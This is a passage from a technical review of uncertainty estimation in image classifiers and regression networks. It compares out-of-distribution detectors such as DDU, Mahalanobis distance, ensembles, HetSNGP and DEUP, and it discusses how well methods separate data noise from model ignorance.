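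Mukhoti and colleagues tested classifiers with far fewer classes, and the new photos were much less like the ones these classifiers were trained on. The table shows the average AUROC over 25 runs of a WideResNet 28-10. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photos in 200 classes. The last column uses the entropy of the averaged predictions.

| Training data | Unfamiliar photos | Class entropy | DDU | Ensemble of five |
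| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, house numbers | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN, house numbers | 0.774 | 0.875 | 0.795 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.831 | 0.830 |

DDU beats the entropy of a single network in every row. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, entropy already works well, putting a house number and a familiar photo in the wrong order in 5.6% of pairs. DDU reduces this to 2.1%. Entropy does much worse with a classifier trained on CIFAR-100. That classifier is right on only about 80% of familiar photos, so many of those photos probably have high entropy too, which makes the house numbers stand out less.

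The study included no loss head or heteroscedastic classifier. To the extent that class entropy represents noise estimates in general, the study shows that they can detect inputs from another dataset well, but still less well than a density in embedding space does.

Embedding densities have their own failures, which depend on the layer. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and fitted densities to the outputs of several layers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five training runs. Layer 34 outputs the ten logits, and STL-10 is another set of photos of animals and vehicles.

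| Unfamiliar input | Layer 1 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 | Ensemble of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN, house numbers | 0.042 | 0.091 | 0.736 | 0.723 |
| STL-10 photos | 0.790 | 0.821 | 0.651 | 0.806 |
| CIFAR-10 photos with added pixel noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 photos turned by 90° | 0.553 | 0.543 | 0.757 | 0.824 |

The first-layer AUROC of 0.042 is far worse than guessing because house numbers almost always looked more typical of CIFAR-10 than real CIFAR-10 photos did. Postels and colleagues connect this with a known problem of models that estimate the density of images directly. It probably happens because house numbers are plain, smooth images whose simple features lie near the middle of the range for CIFAR-10, where the density is high, even though few CIFAR-10 photos look like them.

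The same first layer detected photos with added noise perfectly, but the logits detected them poorly. Early layers respond to texture, which changes a lot when noise is added but hardly at all when a photo is rotated by 90 degrees. A house number differs from a photo of a truck mainly in its content, which only later layers capture. But the first layer of a network trained on SVHN detected CIFAR-10 photos with an AUROC of 0.991. So no single layer is reliable for every kind of unfamiliar input.

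### New classes

Photos of new classes are harder to detect because they share the style of the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100, whose photos have the same size and a similar look. DDU beat entropy by only 0.019, and the ensemble did slightly better than DDU.

For this reason, Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, joins features from an early and a late layer of a ResNet-18, scales the result to a length of 1, and computes the Mahalanobis distance. A small network then combines this distance, the cosine similarity to the class means, and the class entropy into one score. In the next table, all networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and the new classes are the 50 from CIFAR-100 that have no close relative in CIFAR-10.

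| Score | House numbers | New classes | Random noise | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top class probability | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 | 0.679 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.883 |
| Ray's combined score | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

The plain Mahalanobis distance detected new classes little better than chance and much less well than the top class probability. The nearest-neighbour distance did better than both. It used the same embeddings as the plain Mahalanobis distance, so the embeddings did contain information about unfamiliarity. The plain Mahalanobis distance failed because it summarises each class as a mean with a shared covariance.

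Ray's combined score did best in every column, but the comparison favours it. The small network had trained on random noise and on house numbers, though on different images from those in the test. When Ray left the house numbers out of training, the AUROC on them was still 0.922, so training on them explains little of the gain. The backbone may explain more, because a better classifier usually has better features for OOD detection. The network behind the combined score classified 93.1% of CIFAR-10 photos correctly, compared with 87.1% for the network used for the top class probability and both simple distances. Ray also gives no result for the two-layer distance without the entropy and the cosine similarity.

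The title refers to a further finding about CenterLoss, a training term that pulls the embeddings of each class together. The average AUROC was 0.937 with CenterLoss and 0.948 without it, although tighter classes might be expected to make outsiders easier to detect. Ray suggests that tightening the classes distorts the covariance used to compute the distance. The evidence is thin because the comparison uses only one run of each version. Five runs with CenterLoss gave 0.934 ± 0.009, so the difference is not much larger than the variation between runs.

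Entropy did worst on ImageNet-O, a set of photos whose classes are not among the 1,000 of standard ImageNet. Mukhoti and colleagues report these AUROCs, with disagreement as the score for the ensemble:

| Network | Class entropy | DDU | Ensemble of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.514 | 0.713 | 0.624 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 0.527 | 0.731 | 0.648 |
| VGG-16 | 0.507 | 0.543 | 0.606 |

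Entropy is close to chance for all three networks. ImageNet-O contains photos chosen because a ResNet-50 assigned them to a known class with high confidence. A score based on confidence is bound to fail on such photos, so the test shows how badly entropy can do, not how it does on an average new class. DDU's advantage is real but depends on the network. On VGG-16, which has neither residual connections nor spectral normalisation, DDU gained little and did worse than the ensemble.

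The distance can also be part of the classifier. Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) trained a network to sort galaxies into nine shapes. It uses the negative distances from the embedding to a learned prototype for each class in place of ordinary logits. A galaxy far from every prototype counts as unfamiliar. At the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar images, the network rejected nearly 90% more unfamiliar images than an ordinary classifier did. Its accuracy on the nine shapes stayed at 97%. The new training loss also changed the embeddings, so the distance score may account for only part of the improvement.

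None of these tests of new classes included a loss head or a heteroscedastic classifier. The case against the heads therefore rests on the results for class entropy and on the argument that a sharp photo of a new class contains no noise for a head to detect. A good loss head's output stays close to class entropy on familiar data, but its training doesn't require the two to agree on a new class, such as a pangolin. The claim that the heads are weak is most plausible for new classes, although the heads have been tested least on them.

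### Regression

Regression networks have no class entropy, so the rivals of a variance head are ensembles and measures on the embedding. Postels and colleagues show how to extend an embedding density to this case. A classifier's density is a sum over classes, and for a numerical output $y$ the sum becomes an integral:

$$q(z) = \int q(z \mid y)\, q(y)\, dy$$

Here $z$ is the embedding. They estimated $q(z \mid y)$ with a normalising flow, a network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one, and computed the integral numerically.

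In a test on a wavy curve with a gap in the training data, the embedding density, an ensemble and a Gaussian process all gave high uncertainty in the gap and low uncertainty where there was data. The test was simple, with one input variable, and it included no variance head.

Studies that do include a variance head compare it with something other than class entropy or embedding geometry. In Kendall and Gal's depth experiment, the predicted noise fell on indoor photos while model uncertainty rose. The molecule test by Jordahn and colleagues compared only variance heads with each other, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.97. A variance head can therefore detect unfamiliar molecules very well or not at all, depending on how it was trained and what it predicts. For regression, the evidence suggests that variance heads are unreliable detectors rather than consistently weak ones. These studies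 did not test whether an embedding density would have been more dependable on the same molecules.

### Ordinary errors

Good OOD detectors are often bad at finding a classifier's ordinary mistakes. Shin and Kim report that the Mahalanobis distance, the nearest-neighbour distance and the related ViM score consistently rank errors worse than the top class probability does, often by a wide margin. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, most methods came within 0.014 of the ordinary classifier's AUROC for detecting errors on clean ImageNet photos. The Mahalanobis method scored far lower and did no better when all the photos were damaged. It improved only on mixtures of clean and damaged photos, because it flags the damaged ones and the network makes more mistakes on those.

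In the two-feature example, the average training photo has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2 from its class mean, with each feature contributing 1. The blurred dog's 2.25 is therefore ordinary, although the classifier has only even odds of naming it correctly. A system that rejected photos by distance alone would accept the blurred dog, and one that used entropy alone would accept the pangolin.

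## Pairing a noise estimate with a measure of unfamiliarity

To catch both the blurred dog and the pangolin, a system needs a measure of unfamiliarity as well as a noise estimate. Researchers have added this measure by training several networks, building distance into the output layer, predicting the loss on new data, or computing a second score. In each case, it is worth checking whether the two numbers measure different things or just rise and fall together.

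### Ensembles of variance heads

Suppose $M$ networks each predict a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $v_m$ for the same input. To turn them into one prediction, imagine picking a network at random and drawing $y$ from its normal distribution. For network $m$, the average of $y^2$ is $v_m + \mu_m^2$. Averaging this over the networks and subtracting the square of the overall mean $\bar\mu$ gives the law of total variance:

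$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m v_m + \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m^2 - \bar\mu^2\right)$$

The average of the predicted variances is the noise estimate. The term in brackets is the variance of the predicted means, which measures how much the networks' predictions differ. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, trace this use of the two terms to Kendall and Gal.

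If three networks predict means of 1, 2 and 3 and a variance of 0.5 each, the noise estimate is 0.5. The squared means average 4.67 and the square of the overall mean is 4, so the disagreement is 0.67 and the total variance is 1.17. The disagreement tends to be too low with so few networks. With three networks, it averages only two thirds of the variance in the means of a very large ensemble, and with five, it averages four fifths.

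Disagreement helps with unfamiliar inputs because training pulls the networks together only where there are data. But nothing forces them apart elsewhere. In the earlier example of a network trained on $y = x^2$ up to $x = 3$, the prediction at $x = 6$ was 27 and the true value 36. If three such networks predicted 26, 27 and 28, their disagreement would again be 0.67, although the squared error of their average is 81. Averaged over the networks, the expected squared error has three parts:

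$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathbb{E}\left[(y - \mu_m)^2\right] = \sigma^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2 + (f - \bar\mu)^2$$

where $f$ is the true mean. The last part is the error that all the networks share, and the ensemble has no way to see it at an unfamiliar input. At a familiar input, each variance head learns its own network's squared error along with the noise, so the noise estimate already contains some of the disagreement and some of the shared error.

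For classifiers, the corresponding split uses entropy. With $p_m$ the class probabilities from network $m$ and $\bar p$ their average,

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_c p_{m,c}\log\frac{p_{m,c}}{\bar p_c}$$

If one network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, the total entropy is 0.61, of which 0.51 counts as noise and 0.10 as disagreement. Unlike variance, entropy has a maximum, which is $\log K$ for $K$ classes. As de Jong and colleagues note, an input with the highest possible noise estimate therefore has a disagreement of zero, however unfamiliar it is to the model.

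### Distance in the output layer

*Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (Fortuin, Collier and colleagues, 2021) combines both kinds of uncertainty in one network. Its model, HetSNGP, adds the predicted logit noise of a heteroscedastic classifier to the output of an SNGP, a spectral-normalised network whose last layer is a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process treats a function as random and correlates its values at nearby points, so a training image reduces uncertainty mainly for images with similar embeddings.

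An exact Gaussian process would be too expensive for large datasets. SNGP approximates it by computing random cosine features $\psi(x)$ from the embedding and fitting a linear layer to them. The variance of the logit for class $c$ is then

$$\psi(x)^\top C_c\,\psi(x) + \Sigma_{cc}(x), \qquad C_c^{-1} = I + \sum_i p_{i,c}(1-p_{i,c})\,\psi(x_i)\psi(x_i)^\top$$

where the sum runs over the training images and $\Sigma(x)$ is the predicted noise covariance. Suppose $\psi(x)$ has length 1, and 100 training images share these features and have a probability of 0.5 for class $c$. The distance term is then $1/(1 + 100 \times 0.25)$, or about 0.04. If no training image has overlapping features, it is 1. With a predicted noise variance of 0.5, the total is 0.54 for the familiar image and 1.5 for the unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar image gets the extra variance however little noise the head predicts for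 it.

The order in which the model adds the two parts matters. In the other arrangements Fortuin and colleagues tried, the two parts competed, with the noise head typically fitting as much of the uncertainty as it could. HetSNGP was the only design they found that reliably separated them.

HetSNGP worked as intended on small artificial problems. A classifier with logit noise alone was overconfident about a cluster of points away from the training data, while SNGP and HetSNGP were uncertain there. On three concentric rings with different amounts of label noise, accuracy was 80.4% for an ordinary network, 84.1% for SNGP, 85.3% with logit noise alone and 86.6% for HetSNGP.

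The next table gives results for images, in percent. ImageNet-A consists of photos chosen because ImageNet classifiers get them wrong. The last three rows are for networks trained on ImageNet-21k.

| Test images | Ordinary | Logit noise only | SNGP only | HetSNGP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.8 | 80.7 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 45.5 | 44.7 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| ImageNet | 75.9 | 77.1 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
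| ImageNet-C | 41.9 | 42.4 | 42.0 | 42.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet-21k (precision) | 47.1 | 48.0 | 46.8 | 47.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 60.3 | 59.0 | 60.2 | 61.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 14.9 | 13.2 | 16.5 | 17.2 |

On ImageNet and ImageNet-21k, HetSNGP kept most of the gain from logit noise. It was the most accurate model on all the shifted sets here, by 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points. An ensemble of four HetSNGPs reached 45.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 44.9% for ensembles of each of the other three models. The ensemble results come from a single run.

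But these are accuracies, and a network can classify shifted images better without being better at flagging them. SNGP alone was better calibrated on ImageNet-C, with a calibration error of 0.046 against 0.085 for HetSNGP. When Fortuin and colleagues measured OOD detection directly, with networks trained on CIFAR-100, every model was close to chance. HetSNGP had an AUROC of 0.50 on CIFAR-10 photos and 0.53 on photos of places, and SNGP had 0.49 and 0.52. Mukhoti and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.82 on other datasets from the plain class entropy of a CIFAR-100 classifier, so something about Fortuin and colleagues' test may have been unusual. Even so, their results don't support the claim that HetSNGP detects unfamiliar inputs well.

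On ImageNet-21k, SNGP and HetSNGP fitted the data poorly when the distance term was active, so Fortuin and colleagues replaced the random last-layer weights with their single best values in both training and testing. This removes the distance term from the variance. The gains in the last two rows must therefore come from something else, perhaps the different form of the output layer.

### Predicted loss minus noise

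DEUP, the method by Lahlou and colleagues, tries to capture the shared error that an ensemble misses. Its target is the excess risk, which is the pointwise risk (the expected loss at one input) minus the part that comes from noise. With a fixed dataset, the algorithm is short:

1. Train the main model $h$ and freeze it.
2. Compute its loss on each example in a held-out set.
3. Train an error predictor $e(x)$ on those losses with squared error.
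4. Subtract a noise estimate $a(x)$, giving the uncertainty score $u(x) = e(x) - a(x)$.

Mucsányi and colleagues point out that this is the three-part split of the error applied to a single network. With only one network, disagreement is zero, so all of the error except the noise counts as bias.

The hard part is finding $a(x)$. It is zero if the data have no noise. If the same input can be measured several times, as in biologists' replicate experiments, the variance of the measurements gives an estimate. For $K$ measurements, one multiplies their average squared deviation by $K/(K-1)$ to remove the bias, then trains a second predictor on the results. An instrument's stated error margin can also provide the estimate. When none of these is available, Lahlou and colleagues set $a(x)$ to zero and treat the predicted loss as a cautious upper estimate. This is reasonable for ranking inputs if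 the noise is about the same everywhere.

A variance head on the same network is not a suitable source for $a(x)$, because its target is $\sigma^2 + b^2$, the same as the expected squared loss, and subtracting one from the other would leave roughly nothing. Class entropy isn't suitable either. In the earlier example of an overconfident network, subtracting the class entropy of 0.33 from the pointwise risk of 0.76 leaves 0.44 (before rounding), but the true excess risk was only 0.15. The noise estimate therefore has to come from outside the network whose excess risk is being estimated.

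In active learning, the error predictor also needs information about the current training set, because the main model keeps changing. Lahlou and colleagues give it up to four inputs:

- the example $x$ itself
- a flag for whether $x$ is already in the training set
- the logarithm of an estimated density of the training data at $x$
- the logarithm of the variance between models at $x$, for example from an ensemble

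The method can create training data for the error predictor before the first round by splitting the initial data into parts, training a model on all but one, and recording the losses on the part left out. The error predictor did not give reliable estimates when its only input was the example itself. Adding the example to the other inputs helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

DEUP can therefore use a density or an ensemble without assuming that its scale is correct. In one demonstration, Lahlou and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to points on either side of a gap, and the true curve in the gap lay far outside its error band. DEUP used held-out data to learn how large the errors were for a given predicted variance, and produced a more realistic band. They also report that DEUP improved existing methods for finding the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate,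 and that it could guide exploration in reinforcement learning. They tested its estimates on image classification and on predicting how drugs work in combination.

The optimisation tests had no noise, and in another group of tests $a(x)$ was set to zero because there was no way to estimate it. Those experiments support the error predictor and its extra inputs but don't test subtracting $a(x)$. DEUP also shares a limit with an ordinary loss head. If the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training data, few of them have a low density, and the error predictor has to extrapolate to an unfamiliar input such as a pangolin, like any other network. Active learning eases this because each round can add errors from new regions.

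### Two scores from different parts of the network

The simplest pair combines class entropy from the output layer with a distance or density from the embedding, and it needs no new training. DDU, for example, combines softmax entropy with embedding density.

Adding the density score to the entropy works badly because, as Mucsányi and colleagues note, the density score is usually much larger and dominates the sum. Separate thresholds avoid this problem. In the example with two features, if embeddings are normally distributed, 95% of ordinary photos have a squared Mahalanobis distance below 6. The pangolin, at 16, is well above that. The blurred dog, at 2.25, passes, but an entropy limit of 0.5 would catch it. Separate thresholds also allow a different response to each problem. De Jong and colleagues suggest asking a person about an unfamiliar object and taking a new picture when the object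 isn't visible.

On ImageNet, class entropy and Mahalanobis distance had a rank correlation of only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues consider such pairs a promising route to separate estimates of noise and unfamiliarity, and suspect that they work because the two scores come from different places in the network. But a low correlation doesn't show that the scores measure these two things, since a random number would have a correlation of zero with entropy. The Mahalanobis detector recognized unfamiliar images only when the damage to them was close to what its logistic regression had trained on. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of data noise, because most scores based on class probabilities follow the network's own error more closely than they follow human disagreement.

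### How much correlation is unavoidable

The standard entropy split does much worse on this test. Mucsányi and colleagues computed its noise and disagreement parts for twelve methods, including deep ensembles and the heteroscedastic classifiers. The rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10. Adding damaged photos to increase the epistemic uncertainty did not lower the correlation much on ImageNet and raised it further on CIFAR-10.

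Even perfect estimates of noise and unfamiliarity would be somewhat correlated, because ambiguous photos are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, which gives a network fewer similar examples to learn from. To find out how much this accounts for, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced the estimated noise with the entropy of human labels and correlated that with a measure of disagreement within each method. The correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the correlations above 0.78 are mostly caused by flaws in the split rather than by the photos themselves.

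The true unavoidable level could be higher than 0.45, because human labels measure ambiguity only roughly and measurement error tends to pull a correlation towards zero. The gap between 0.45 and 0.78 is probably large enough for the conclusion to hold anyway. The shared error is harder to separate from noise. On CIFAR-10, its rank correlation with human label entropy was above 0.59 for every method, and Mucsányi and colleagues think this may be a fundamental obstacle on that dataset.

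### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

De Jong and colleagues object to judging a pair of estimates by their correlation, because if noise and ignorance occur together in a dataset, two perfect estimates must also correlate. They require each estimate to rise with its own target and to stay the same when only the other kind of uncertainty changes. They call the second condition orthogonality. Without it, a method that reported the total uncertainty as both estimates would pass.

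They test this with two experiments. In one, they train on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change the model's ignorance and leave the noise alone. In the other, they shuffle the labels of between 0% and 100% of the examples, which adds noise and should leave ignorance roughly constant. Write $u_a$ and $u_e$ for the estimates of noise and ignorance, and $U_a$ and $U_e$ for the true quantities, for which the drop in accuracy in each experiment stands in. Their uncertainty disentanglement error is

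$$\mathrm{UDE} = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big(|\rho(u_a,U_a) - 1| + |\rho(u_e,U_e) - 1| + |\rho(u_a,U_e)| + |\rho(u_e,U_a)|\Big)$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation. A perfect pair scores 0. Reporting the total uncertainty twice would score 0.5, since the last two terms would each be 1.

The table gives averages over two image datasets, one dataset of wine measurements and one of brain recordings. "Logit variances" means a variance head on the logits, where the average predicted variance estimates the noise and the variance of the mean logits measures ignorance.

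| Source of several predictions | Logit variances | Entropy split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching off random units | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Switching off random weights | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Random weights in the last layers (Flipout) | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.59 | 0.43 |

By this measure, the variance head on the logits separated data noise from unfamiliarity no better than using the same number for both. When de Jong and colleagues shuffled labels in CIFAR-10, both of the head's estimates went up. This fits the earlier finding that labels don't determine a classifier's logit variance. The entropy split did somewhat better but also failed on orthogonality.

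When the method failed, it was usually because the noise estimate changed with the size of the training set. On CIFAR-10, de Jong and colleagues found that the estimate rose with more training data, whereas Mucsányi and colleagues saw it fall. This may be because de Jong and colleagues trained for more epochs on the smaller sets, which gives a network more chance to memorise the labels and become overconfident. The estimate should have stayed constant, because the test photos are equally ambiguous whatever the size of the training set.

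Pretraining also affects the UDE. Three networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had a UDE of 0.55, compared with 0.33 for networks trained from scratch. This is a reason for caution about the ImageNet correlations above, since Mucsányi and colleagues started from a pretrained network.

De Jong and colleagues trained ensembles of three networks from scratch on ImageNet. Disagreement between the networks closely followed the size of the training set and had a correlation of only 0.015 with the added label noise. The noise estimate followed the label noise, but it also had a correlation of 0.95 in absolute value with the effect of training set size, so only disagreement passed the test. These results come from one run with four levels per experiment, and a correlation over four points is imprecise.

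This can be true even if the two parts rank individual photos almost identically. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando swapped up to half of the "cat" and "dog" labels in CIFAR-10. The average noise estimate rose while the average disagreement hardly moved, but photos with a high noise estimate still had high disagreement at every swap rate. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that success on averages doesn't guarantee success on single inputs, which a system needs when it decides about one photo. Shuffling labels at random also adds the same noise everywhere, so it doesn't test whether a head can find the noisier inputs.

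De Jong and colleagues also left each class out of training in turn and used both estimates to detect it, in one of the few tests of a variance head on new classes. With an ensemble on CIFAR-10, the noise estimate from the logit variances had an AUROC of 0.68, and the matching measure of ignorance had 0.71. With the entropy split, noise had 0.69 and disagreement had 0.70. The researchers had expected the noise estimates to be near 0.5 and suggest that the networks map new classes to the same features as old ones. The noise estimates were nearly as good as disagreement at detecting new classes, but neither was good, and the study had no embedding distance to compare them with.

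### Modelling the inputs

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando argue that no split of the predicted class probabilities can be sufficient. All such scores are about $y$ given $x$, and none measures whether $x$ itself is plausible. They want models to represent the joint distribution

$$p(x, y \mid \mathcal{D}) = p(x \mid \mathcal{D})\; p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data. They call doubt about $x$ domain uncertainty and treat it as separate from both noise and ignorance.

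Part of their case is that disagreement among $M$ networks can't exceed $\log M$. For any class, the average probability from the networks is at most the largest probability any of them gives, and at least that divided by $M$. Taking logarithms and averaging over the classes puts the total entropy between some value $L$ and $L + \log M$. The average entropy of the individual networks is also at least $L$, so the difference between the two entropies, which measures disagreement, is at most $\log M$. For five networks, the limit is 1.61, so very different degrees of unfamiliarity could get much the same score.

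The bound is correct, but it seems unlikely to be the main problem in practice. Disagreement reaches $\log M$ only if no two networks give any probability to the same class. The two networks that gave "dog" 0.9 and 0.5 have a disagreement of 0.10, far below their limit of 0.69. The other argument is stronger. Networks can all confidently agree on an unfamiliar input, and then their disagreement is near zero however many there are.

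Aldomà and colleagues trained five small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 photos and 20% SVHN house numbers. House numbers were more common among images with high total entropy, but many ordinary photos also had high entropy, so a threshold would have rejected both. Disagreement was not systematically higher for house numbers, and at a given noise estimate it was lower on average when the mixture contained more of them. The networks were only about 68% accurate on CIFAR-10, which left many ordinary photos with high entropy. A better classifier might have separated the two groups more clearly.

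They then removed the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest. Disagreement worked worst, the noise estimate and the top class probability did better, and the top probability multiplied by $p(x)$ did best. But this $p(x)$ was the true value, which no one has in practice, so the experiment shows how much a perfect detector would help but not that anyone can build one. The gain from $p(x)$ is also close to guaranteed, because the networks are wrong about every house number. Rejecting all of those raises accuracy from about 54% to 68% without any ranking of the CIFAR-10 photos.

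The main objection Aldomà and colleagues consider is that the density of photos is very hard to estimate. Generative models sometimes give images from another dataset a higher density than their own training data. Many OOD detectors therefore use distances in embedding space instead of estimating $p(x)$. Aldomà and colleagues accept that more computing power wouldn't remove the difficulty, but still think models should approximate the density in a graded way.

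They also concede that the joint probability doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. An input with a density of 0.01 and a top class probability of 0.9 has the same product, 0.009, as an input with a density of 0.02 and a top class probability of 0.45. The first may be a sharp image of a pangolin and the second a blurred image of a dog. They mention filtering inputs by density before the classifier runs as a way to save computation, and this would also keep the two numbers separate.
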